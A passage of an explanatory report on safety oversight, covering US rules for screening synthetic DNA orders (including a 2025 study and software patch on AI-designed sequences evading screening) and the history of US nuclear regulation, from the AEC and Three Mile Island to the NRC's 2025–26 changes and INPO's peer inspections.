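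The result shows that a company could belong to the IGSC and still accept such an order. It is weaker evidence of how often a real criminal would succeed, because buying DNA is only one step towards making a working virus. Some researchers argue that the necessary laboratory skill is a greater obstacle because people cannot learn it from written instructions. A criminal could also obtain a germ in other ways.

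### When competitors repaired their software together

A later test led to a repair instead of a public dispute. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins could help dangerous sequences evade some screening software. The team included the competing DNA suppliers IDT and Twist, and IBBIS, Raytheon BBN Technologies, Battelle and Aclid, which develop screening tools. Together they helped produce a software patch. In a second test, the patched software caught 97% of the dangerous sequences.

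Computer security specialists call this approach coordinated disclosure. People who find a flaw tell those who can fix it, then publish once a repair is ready. The *Science* study could therefore report both the weakness and the results of the repair. Publishing first would have left every company using the affected software exposed while the software's developers worked on a fix.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a harder test of four repaired tools. Without further changes, two reliably detected dangerous sequences in fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), a stricter standard than the US framework set. The other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, still thinks developers urgently need new kinds of screening because AI design tools keep advancing.

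Cooperation was easier here than in the 2009 dispute because the developers did not have to agree on a common product or on who should pay for human experts, and nobody gained by leaving a known flaw open. A few software developers can also improve screening at many DNA companies at once. The 2025 study is good evidence that competitors can repair a shared defence quickly, but a patch helps only companies that screen orders and install it.

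### From guidance to a condition of funding

HHS issued its first screening guidance, which was voluntary, in October 2010. It advised suppliers of double-stranded DNA to check every customer and to follow up on an order if any stretch of it matched a regulated germ or toxin more closely than anything else. At a workshop in January 2010, one participant had warned that official approval of this simple method might lead companies to drop more thorough ones to save money. Some people in the industry considered the final guidance a lower standard than the one they already met. When a government endorses a weak rule, careful companies can find it harder to justify the cost of a stronger one.

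HHS promised regular reviews but took 13 years to replace the guidance, while IGSC updated its protocol twice in that time. A White House review in 2018 stalled, and work did not resume until August 2020. The new version of October 2023 was still voluntary, but it extended the advice to RNA and single-stranded DNA, to users and resellers, and to makers of benchtop machines. It also reduced the length of the stretches to be checked from 200 nucleotides to 50 and added dangerous sequences from germs that no law yet controlled.

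In the same month that the 2023 guidance appeared, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to go further. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) followed in April. From 26 April 2025, researchers with federal life-science grants would have to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that followed the framework. This gave the government leverage over companies it did not fund, since they would have to screen orders to keep these customers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal money.

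The framework shared a weakness with the industry's codes in that companies simply declared that they complied. Biden had ordered two agencies to develop standards and stress tests, but neither agency finished before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. On 5 May, nine days after the purchasing rule was due to start, Trump directed the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, in the same order that suspended gain-of-function research.

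The office missed the deadline by 15 months, and in the meantime researchers did not know which rules applied. Epstein and colleagues describe the order as rescinding the framework, but on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, ASPR, the HHS preparedness office, announced only that agencies would revise or replace it. Researchers also disagreed about whether the 2023 guidance still applied.

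The White House finally issued a replacement on 5 November 2026. The main changes since 2010 are as follows:

| US measure | Status | Who checks the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | Voluntary | Nobody |
| 2023 guidance | Voluntary | Nobody, though it encourages companies to evaluate themselves |
| 2024 framework | Condition of federal funding, due to start in April 2025 | The supplier declares its own compliance |
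| 2026 policy | Condition of federal funding, phased in until October 2027 | A federal institute verifies screening tools and tests suppliers |

### What is in force now

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological risks, describes the new policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a screening tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also confirm who their customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years.

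The policy adds several things that IGSC lacks. NIST will write the standards, maintain the official list of dangerous sequences, and red-team both the screening tools and the suppliers. Verified tools will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a company can no longer leave a suspicious order unreported. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified tool has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

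The penalties fall mainly on buyers, who can lose funding and be ineligible for it for up to five years, as under the gain-of-function policy. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Compliance also affects payments under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Universities therefore have a strong reason to check where their laboratories buy DNA, and a supplier that lost its certification would lose those customers.

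These measures have not had time to work, as the requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. In the article, Drew Endy, the Stanford bioengineer who helped organise the Spirit of Asilomar meeting, welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would have enough money for so much work in so little time. NIST's duties under the policy depend on available funding. Without it, the tests that distinguish this policy from its predecessors could be late or superficial.

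Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. The policy encourages but does not require suppliers that serve both federal grantees and private customers to screen everyone. Suppliers with no federally funded customers have little reason to pay for screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out in the same Chinese article that the rule on benchtop machines covers only new ones, not those already in laboratories. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange old machines but do not have to.

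Only Congress can close the gap for private buyers. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which senators introduced in January 2026, would require every company that sells synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the United States to screen orders and verify customers. The Commerce Department would list the dangerous sequences. NTI wants lawmakers to combine the bipartisan Senate and House bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. In GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials called for compulsory screening.

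Major American suppliers also support a law that covers the whole market, because they have been competing against companies that skip the checks. These suppliers organised in 2006 partly to avoid badly written regulation, so their support is credible evidence that the voluntary system left responsible companies at a disadvantage. However, large suppliers stand to gain from rules that smaller competitors find expensive, and Hopkins warns that companies could gain too much influence over their regulator.

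Opponents of compulsory screening have two main objections. Some researchers believe that university oversight already keeps synthetic DNA in safe hands and that more screening would be largely for show. Others accept the need for screening but oppose a particular law. A 2021 Maryland bill would have fined uncertified suppliers up to $1,000 a day. The state's technology council objected that companies needed one federal rule rather than a patchwork of state ones, and the sponsors withdrew the bill before a vote.

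Other governments face the same choice between advice and law. Britain published guidance for suppliers and users in October 2024. It resembles the American guidance of 2023 but also asks suppliers to have customers update their information every 18 months. The EU Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would legally require suppliers to screen orders, regardless of who funds the customer. The proposal was still under consideration in June 2026. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard in 2024 that covers screening and customer checks, but only for double-stranded DNA. Companies have to follow it only if a law or a customer requires it.

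International screening matters because DNA is easy to ship. *Double-Edged DNA* warns that rules in the United States alone could drive criminals to the few foreign suppliers that refuse to screen. Hopkins is more hopeful and thinks foreign companies may adopt American requirements to sell to American customers. This seems likely for large exporters, but a small company that sells only in its own country would not have that incentive.

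## From the Atomic Energy Commission to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The United States has required a federal licence to run a private nuclear power plant since 1954, but it requires none to sell synthetic DNA. Nuclear regulators have therefore had a power over companies that NIH lacked. But for the first twenty years, the Atomic Energy Commission, which issued the licences, was also responsible for making the industry grow.

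### One agency with two jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 and gave the government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies. Walker, who wrote *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (2000) as the regulator's official historian, explains that the Act made the AEC responsible for continuing to make weapons, encouraging commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. Congress was in a hurry mostly because it feared falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union, not because the country was short of electricity.

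AEC officials cared about safety, if only because an accident could ruin the young industry. But they also worried about scaring off investors. In 1955 one commissioner, Willard Libby, said the "great hazard" was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill nuclear power at birth.

The conflict soon affected a decision. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, told the AEC privately that nobody had enough information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. The commissioners granted a construction permit anyway. AEC rules let a company start building while safety questions were still open, as long as it answered them before it applied to operate the plant. By then a company had spent most of the money, which must have made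 it harder for the AEC to refuse permission to operate.

Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, many of them at least four times as large as any that had run before. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50%, while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%.

### The core cooling tests

Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, because the products of fission are radioactive. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core again within a minute or so, or the fuel may start to melt. The AEC had counted on the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, to hold whatever escaped. In 1967 an AEC task force acknowledged that in larger reactors a molten core might break through it. Public safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling systems that engineers had designed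 almost entirely from simplified computer calculations.

Researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling in late 1970 and early 1971 on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the water escape through a break and then injected the emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the coolant, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model was too unlike a real reactor to prove that real systems would fail, but computer programs of the kind the AEC relied on to license plants had not predicted the result.

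The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet and withheld information from the congressional committee that oversaw it. Utilities were demanding faster licences at the time, and the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to support a new reactor programme. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim standards for emergency cooling. Walker notes that some plants would have to run at lower power to meet them. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, an account from the period that is sympathetic to the AEC's critics, calls the standards "remarkably convenient" for the industry because every plant operating or awaiting a licence could comply.

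The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at MIT, publicised the failed tests and challenged the standards in licensing cases. The AEC agreed to a single national hearing so that the same argument would not hold up one plant after another. The hearing opened in January 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. According to Ford and Kendall's *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1974), the members of the hearing board were AEC employees. For the critics, Daniel Ford, a young economist, questioned many of the witnesses, and Henry Kendall, a physicist, was the main technical expert.

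### What the AEC's own experts thought

The critics threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, and the AEC released several internal memos. In one, written before the standards came out, Morris Rosen, head of the branch that assessed reactor safety systems, and his deputy Robert Colmar warned that the computer programs could not predict cooling well enough to justify a licence. Colmar told the hearing that the standards were "a triumph of hope over reason".

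Experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had shown fuel rods swelling and bursting at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the limit in the AEC's standards. The AEC cancelled funding for the work in June 1971, the same month it issued the standards. P. L. Rittenhouse, the Oak Ridge scientist who had run the experiments, testified that many colleagues shared his doubts, and he read out 28 names when a lawyer asked for proof.

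Even the task force that wrote the standards was divided. Norman Lauben, one of its members, explained that if one number in the calculations were 20% lower, which was within measurement error, a system that met the standards might not prevent a meltdown. The task force's chairman, Stephen Hanauer, disagreed but admitted under questioning that Lauben understood that part of the problem better than he did.

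Milton Shaw directed both the development of new reactors and research on the safety of existing ones. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research for the AEC's contractor in Idaho, testified that Shaw's office had made the laboratory cut from its reports almost everything about what the failed tests might mean for real plants. Haire thought the office wanted to avoid questions from the public. Shaw agreed that this was "censoring" in a sense, but said he was keeping speculation out of factual reports. A reporter for *Science* found that between 1965 and 1968 the AEC had diverted or failed to spend $12 million that Congress had provided for safety research.

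Rosen lost his post as the hearing began and moved to an advisory position. Haire lost his post after testifying, though officials denied they were punishing him. The critics also obtained a list of tips for AEC witnesses, including "Never disagree with established policy."

The final rule made what Walker calls small but important changes to the interim standards. In 1973 a new AEC chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw's division, and Shaw left the agency. The dissenters had shown that the AEC claimed more certainty than its own specialists did, though not that emergency cooling would fail. Later experience was fairly reassuring. The AEC had the knowledge it needed, but the people responsible for promoting reactors controlled the research money and edited the reports.

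### The split of 1974

In 1974 Congress divided the AEC in two. The Energy Research and Development Administration, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over developing nuclear technology. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety. Critics of nuclear power had wanted this separation for years, but after the oil embargo of 1973 Nixon asked for a new agency because he hoped it would license plants faster.

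The NRC opened in January 1975 and took over the AEC's licensing and rule-making. Its safety decisions were now much harder for promoters of nuclear power to overrule. It also inherited a backlog of unresolved safety questions and the assumption that a reactor would most likely lose its coolant through a break in a large pipe.

Two months later, a technician checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to electrical cables. The fire burned for seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor. That October the NRC published a study, begun under the AEC, which concluded that the risk from nuclear power was very small compared with risks such as fires, dam failures and plane crashes. Other experts argued that the study had overlooked many ways an accident could happen. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement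 of the study's summary.

### The warning from Ohio

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Such a valve should open briefly to relieve pressure and then close. Water was escaping from the reactor, but operators believed from a gauge reading that the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. After about 20 minutes they noticed the open valve and closed a second valve behind it. The reactor had been running at only about 9% of full power, and the core was not damaged.

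Two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that had supplied the reactor, saw how dangerous the same mistake could be at full power. They recommended new instructions telling operators to leave the emergency cooling on. Their memos circulated within the company for months, but the company sent no such instructions to its customers. The NRC also knew about the event but did not explain its significance to other plants.

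On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, Unit 2 of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which was running at nearly full power. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, which the operators took to mean it had closed. They misread the water level as the Ohio crew had, and reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle. More than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak, and about half of the core melted.

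The containment building held. Walker cites an estimate that only 14 or 15 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor escaped. The emergency cooling also worked once operators let it run. Walker's later book, *Three Mile Island* (2004), calls the accident the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation. The lawyers and scientists at the core cooling hearings had argued mainly about large broken pipes, but this accident began with a kind of small leak that operators at another plant had already experienced.

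### The Kemeny and Rogovin inquiries

President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the Three Mile Island accident, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979 the commission reported that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not made mistakes. It blamed those mistakes on poor training, confusing procedures and the failure to learn from earlier events, as well as on the operators themselves. It also found that the NRC was preoccupied with licensing new plants, paid too little attention to how existing ones were running, and still showed traces of the AEC's promotional attitude. The commission said the NRC could not ensure an acceptable level of safety with its current organisation, staff and attitudes.

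The NRC hired a Washington lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, to lead a second inquiry, which reported in January 1980. His team was as harsh as the first inquiry and found that, in effect, nobody was managing the agency. Both inquiries recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter instead kept the commission and gave its chairman more power.

The NRC imposed new requirements for training and licensing operators, and worked with the industry to promote wider use of control-room simulators. It stationed at least two resident inspectors at each site and required evacuation plans for the area within ten miles of each plant. It also set up an office to collect and analyse reports of malfunctions across the country, the measure that most directly addressed the failure after Davis-Besse. Separately, the plant owners founded INPO.

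### Too close to the industry, or too cautious?

Critics have since accused the NRC of two opposite faults. Some say it is too close to the companies it regulates, and one of their best examples is the Davis-Besse plant. In 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks in parts attached to the reactor's lid and drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The agency let the owner wait until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the lid's thick steel in one place, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to save the owner money.

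Critics can also point to the evacuation rule. New York and Massachusetts refused to help plan evacuations around the Shoreham and Seabrook plants, hoping to keep the plants from opening. In 1988 the NRC decided it could accept a utility's own plan, assuming that state officials would help in a real emergency. That assumption was reasonable, but the NRC adopted it after the original rule had become an obstacle to licences.

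Other critics think the NRC is so cautious that it stops construction. Seabrook received its construction permit in 1977 but its full operating licence only in 1990. Shoreham received its permit in 1973 and never entered commercial service. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) quotes a White House spokesman as saying that regulation had "stifled" nuclear energy for decades. Congress shared some of this impatience and in 2024 passed the ADVANCE Act, which told the NRC to regulate more efficiently.

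However, regulation is only one possible reason companies built so few plants. Utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the end of 1978, before Three Mile Island and the rules that followed it. State governments caused much of the delay at Shoreham and Seabrook. In 2012 the NRC licensed two new reactors in South Carolina, but the owners abandoned them half-built in 2017 because costs had soared. Camacho reports that safety advocates blame the shortage of new plants on cheap natural gas, a lack of financing and other factors outside the NRC's control.

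Both criticisms may be partly right. Closing a working plant costs its owner money every day, so the NRC is under pressure to be lenient. It is under less pressure to review new designs quickly, because the cost of delay falls on an applicant who has little to lose yet, and officials aren't blamed for plants that nobody built. The evidence of leniency is easier to judge, because investigators can reconstruct a particular decision, but nobody can say how many reactors companies would have built under a different regulator.

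### The 2025 order and the NRC's independence

In February 2025 President Trump required independent agencies to submit their significant rules to the White House for review. On 23 May he signed four orders on nuclear power. Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to completely rewrite its regulations, decide on new reactors within 18 months, and cut its expert safety committee to the legal minimum. The orders also directed the energy and defence departments to approve reactors of their own on government sites. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that bypassing the NRC's public process could make nuclear power lose the public confidence it needs.

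In June Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson. According to ProPublica, no president had fired an NRC commissioner before. ProPublica used the agency's weekly reports to count 443 departures and 57 arrivals between January 2025 and mid-February 2026. The American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* cites a higher figure from Commissioner Bradley Crowell, who told Congress that the agency lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 staff in 2025.

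Officials from the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, also gained influence over the regulator. One of them, Seth Cohen, sits on a committee that recommends changes to the NRC. ProPublica reports that Cohen told a meeting to assume the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do". E&E News' *DOGE told regulator to ‘rubber stamp’ nuclear* reported a similar message from Adam Blake, an official whom Trump's cost-cutting office had placed at the NRC. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, later told senators that Cohen had made the "rubber-stamp" remark and that he himself had rejected the idea. Another person familiar with the meeting told E&E News that Cohen had only proposed that the two agencies review designs at the same time.

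On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents may dismiss the heads of most independent agencies without cause. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) argues that accidents are now more likely unless the NRC, the industry, insurers and Congress do more to prevent them. This prediction is based on reasoning about incentives, not on safety data.

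Ho Nieh, whom Trump made chairman in January 2026, denies that anything important has changed. "We make and we own our regulatory decisions," he told Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*. Stein argues in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that the NRC was never wholly independent and that this need not be a problem. The Kemeny commission offers some support for that view, since it wanted an administrator whom the president could remove, but it also criticised the NRC for keeping the AEC's promotional attitude. The Department of Energy's role is therefore more worrying than the president's power to fire commissioners, because it again gives a promoter of nuclear power influence over safety rules.

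White House review also makes that influence hard to measure. Draft rules become public only after the White House and the NRC have agreed on them, so outsiders cannot see what the NRC first proposed. The review can also delay changes the administration wants. Commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion energy in May 2025, but it was still at the White House in February 2026.

### Where the new rules stand

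The order set a deadline of November 2026 for the final rules, but Nieh expects the work to continue well into 2027. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray wrote that the overhaul covers 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents.

In October, the NRC finished its first major reactor rule under the order. Companies applying for a commercial licence can now use test results from reactors that the energy and defence departments have approved. In May, 13 campaign groups had argued that the proposal would break the Atomic Energy Act (Beyond Nuclear and NIRS's *13 Organizations* (2026)). Under the final version, applicants must still meet every NRC requirement and explain how their plant differs from the test reactor (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)). Whether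 the NRC's judgement remains independent will depend on how closely its depleted staff check those differences.

A second final rule sets deadlines for hearings in which members of the public contest a licence. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), most should end in about a year. The hearings will also start before the NRC's staff finish their technical review. Opponents may therefore have to argue their case without seeing the staff's conclusions, although the core cooling hearings were so revealing because of internal staff documents.

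In November the NRC moved to narrow the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to focus on new designs and other important safety questions. The committee had objected to the Lake Erie reactor in 1956 and later pressed the AEC to study core melting. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The NRC issued it as a direct final rule, a procedure agencies use when they expect no serious opposition. Comments close on 17 December 2026 (Gayed, *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, 2026).

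The most disputed change is still a proposal. Plant owners must keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", even when doses are already below the legal limits. In July the NRC proposed replacing this duty with fixed thresholds and, in some circumstances, allowing workers' doses to be averaged over several years. The Department of Energy had dropped the same principle from its rules in January, partly to advance its talks with the NRC about relaxing radiation standards. The industry considers the duty too burdensome. Kaptur and Murray asked for the scientific basis of the change, any objections NRC staff had filed, and the evidence that would persuade the agency to restore a requirement it had removed.

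## How US nuclear operators inspect one another

The owners of American nuclear plants also inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit they founded in December 1979. In its report on Three Mile Island, the Kemeny commission had just told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" alongside stricter federal regulation.

James Ellis, a retired admiral who used to run INPO, credits its founding to a shared crisis and a forceful leader, W. S. Lee of Duke Power. His slides for a talk, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), also list an "ultimatum" that made membership mandatory. No law required membership, but every utility with a nuclear plant now belongs.

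### Hostages of each other

In the 1994 study *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees traced the industry's transformation to its leaders' belief that a disaster at one nuclear plant would seriously damage every company that owned one, even the careful ones. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, made the same point when he said "we sink or swim together" in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*.

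The law creates part of this dependence. The Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, limits what plant owners must pay the public after an accident and spreads the cost among them. Each owner buys ordinary liability insurance. If the damage exceeds that coverage, every owner must pay up to a fixed maximum for each of its reactors, wherever the accident happened. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, calls this a "suicide pact" and argues that the industry founded INPO when it belatedly understood what it had agreed to.

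Shared liability can only partly explain why operators inspect one another, because owners already shared it before Three Mile Island and had not set up a body to carry out inspections. The cap on payments also limits what each company stands to lose. The accident showed owners that the public and the government might stop tolerating nuclear power, which was a larger danger than liability.

Operators depended on one another's safety, which gave careful owners a reason to want inspections but did not make careless owners welcome them. Wallace (2011), a utility executive, reports in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that some members challenged INPO during its first five years. Senior executives reviewed the organisation and gave it more authority.

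### What an inspection involves

The best public description of INPO's methods comes from the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which studied them as a possible model for offshore drilling. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* describes the inspections as they worked in about 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest were peers from other companies' plants who joined for that one inspection. INPO matched industry salaries for its own staff so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected. The members covered the cost, $99 million in 2010, in proportion to the number of reactors they owned.

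The team spent two weeks analysing data from the plant and then two weeks on site. Inspectors looked at operations, maintenance and engineering, and watched crews deal with problems in a simulator. Where possible, they also observed a reactor starting up or shutting down. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants just to tick boxes. The team then took a week to write its report and perhaps another to review it with INPO's president.

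Only the utility's chief executive and the site's managers received the results. The plant had to reply with the actions it planned to take. INPO followed up more closely if the plant was performing badly, and it could also arrange for other plants to help. INPO posted useful lessons on a private website after removing the plant's name.

The contacts people make through this work can matter as much as the reports. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, an article by a consultant to the industry, gives an example from 2006. The River Bend plant had problems that threatened its reactor fuel, and one of its operators phoned an engineer he had met at a committee meeting, who worked for a competitor, Exelon. The engineer spent a week at River Bend with his managers' support.

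### Grades, premiums and the board

INPO also gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, about 40% of the grades were 1, between 40% and 50% were 2, and most of the rest were 3 or 4. A 5 meant serious operational problems and triggered a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.

Every year, usually in November, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and showed them the grade of every site. Reliabilityweb describes this as a forced ranking from best to worst. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the larger conference dinner, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

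The other executives in the room understood the technology and could suffer from the next accident, so the executive of a weak plant could not easily dismiss their criticism. They might also offer to lend him staff. Morris told Claims Journal, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

A poor grade also cost money, because the owners' insurer charged the best plants lower premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) insures owners against damage to their own plants and the cost of lost power, which Price-Anderson does not cover. It is a mutual company, so its policyholders share one another's losses. NEIL's staff could read the grades at INPO's office at least once a year but could not take copies. INPO membership is voluntary in law but very hard to give up in practice. A utility that left had to tell NEIL promptly and show how it would replace INPO's oversight.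 None had ever tried to leave, and NEIL's board would probably have discussed cancelling the cover of any that did.

INPO cannot fine a company, revoke its licence or dismiss its managers. If a chief executive ignores its warnings, INPO can raise them with the company's board. It also notifies the NRC when it finds serious problems at a plant.

### Peach Bottom: three years of warnings

INPO used nearly all of these methods against Philadelphia Electric, which ran two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a confidential history of the case for a committee of Philadelphia Electric's directors. The company's president, John Austin, later forwarded it to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

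INPO inspectors found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and told the company's two top executives. A year later they inspected again, sooner than usual, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, saying that standards were "unacceptably low", and travelled to Philadelphia in April 1986 to complain about an error by the operators. The NRC was worried too, and its chairman met Everett privately that November. After its next inspection, INPO raised the grade only to 4.

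The plant kept running until outside engineers working in the control room complained. The company had hired the six engineers from General Electric in late 1986 to make the operators more professional, and the operators resented them. The engineers told managers what they were seeing, got no result, and went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty.

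*Changing Business as Usual* says that INPO's concerns prompted this order, but Pate's letter says that the reports of sleeping operators did, and that the engineers "blew the whistle". Pate's version is more convincing, since he had no reason to play down INPO's part. INPO learned how bad things had been only after the shutdown. Philadelphia Electric refused to show it the records of an internal investigation until December 1987. According to the interviews in those records, everyone in the control room had been asleep on at least one occasion, and operators had played video games and fought with rubber bands.

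The company blamed the operators, but in August 1987 Pate told the directors' committee that INPO blamed the company's senior management. INPO gave the plant another rating of 5 after an inspection in September, and the NRC's commissioners also rejected the company's explanation that month. In October, Everett asked INPO's team why it was still raising problems when the company had just reorganised.

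In his January 1988 letter, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and pointed out that nobody at headquarters had been held accountable. He asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's other owners and the NRC, and supplied a copy for every director. When Austin forwarded the letter on 29 January, he told the NRC that it raised no new substantive issues. Austin resigned five days later, and Everett retired in April, according to a chronology by the campaign group TMIA.

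The NRC let the plant restart in 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the cost to the company at about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest in the NRC's history. Almost all of that came from the shutdown.

INPO had identified much of the problem more than two years before the shutdown, but a grade of 5, private meetings and a series of letters did not make the company fix it. The directors acted after the NRC's order had begun to cost millions of dollars a month. INPO then contributed the judgement of other nuclear operators that the company's own executives were at fault, which the NRC could not easily provide.

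### Davis-Besse: a mistake that everyone shared

INPO and the NRC both failed to prevent acid from corroding a hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse. The hole, which workers found in March 2002, covered 20 to 30 square inches and was more than six inches deep. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, called the damage the most serious safety issue at a commercial plant since Three Mile Island.

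The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid. When the water leaks onto a hot surface, it usually dries and leaves white crystals that do little harm, but wet acid can dissolve about four inches of steel a year. In 1993 the plant owners' groups assured the NRC that routine inspections would find a leak long before it did serious damage, and the NRC agreed. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the damage was preventable and that staff should have found it by the spring of 2000.

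There had been plenty of signs. In 1998 acid had completely dissolved one of the nuts on a valve and almost all of another. Deposits kept fouling the plant's air coolers and radiation monitor filters, and staff dealt with the fouling without finding the leak. During the refuelling shutdown of 2000, workers removed the lid-cleaning equipment after one day, although acid deposits remained. The plant's own auditors then praised the cleaning without looking at the lid. Spending on engineering had fallen by almost 60% in real terms since 1991.

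The task force found that some outside reviewers had noticed the leaks and the corroded valve but had not connected them. INPO's confidential report on the incident, written after the damage had occurred, leaked to *The New York Times* later that year. According to *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002), INPO blamed the plant for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might be doing the same.

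Peer inspectors are good at spotting departures from normal practice, but they can easily miss a danger that the whole industry overlooks. Any experienced visitor would recognise a sleeping operator as a problem, but one who saw acid deposits at Davis-Besse may well have thought them harmless, because the industry and the NRC had both accepted that they were. About a dozen plants in Europe and Canada had spent a decade using a system that detects the leaks behind such deposits, yet no American plant had installed it.

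The NRC's inspections offered little protection against a shared mistake. In 1994 the campaign group Public Citizen compared INPO's evaluations with the NRC's public reports and questioned the differences. The NRC replied that the two bodies' overall assessments of Davis-Besse were in "substantial agreement". That agreement is reassuring only if the two inspectors were likely to make different mistakes.

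### How much credit INPO deserves

American plants perform much better than they did when INPO began. According to Wallace, a typical plant in the 1980s produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power all year, compared with 91% by 2011. Automatic emergency shutdowns at a typical plant fell from seven a year to none, and radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

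It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved. Every utility joined, so there are no similar plants outside INPO to compare with its members. Meanwhile, the NRC was making its own reforms and operators were gaining experience. The capacity factor had already been rising, from 48% in 1971, as Reliabilityweb reports, to about 60% in 1980. Devanney thinks INPO is a far better inspector than the NRC, but attributes much of the increase in the 1980s to growing demand for electricity in regions that had built too many power stations.

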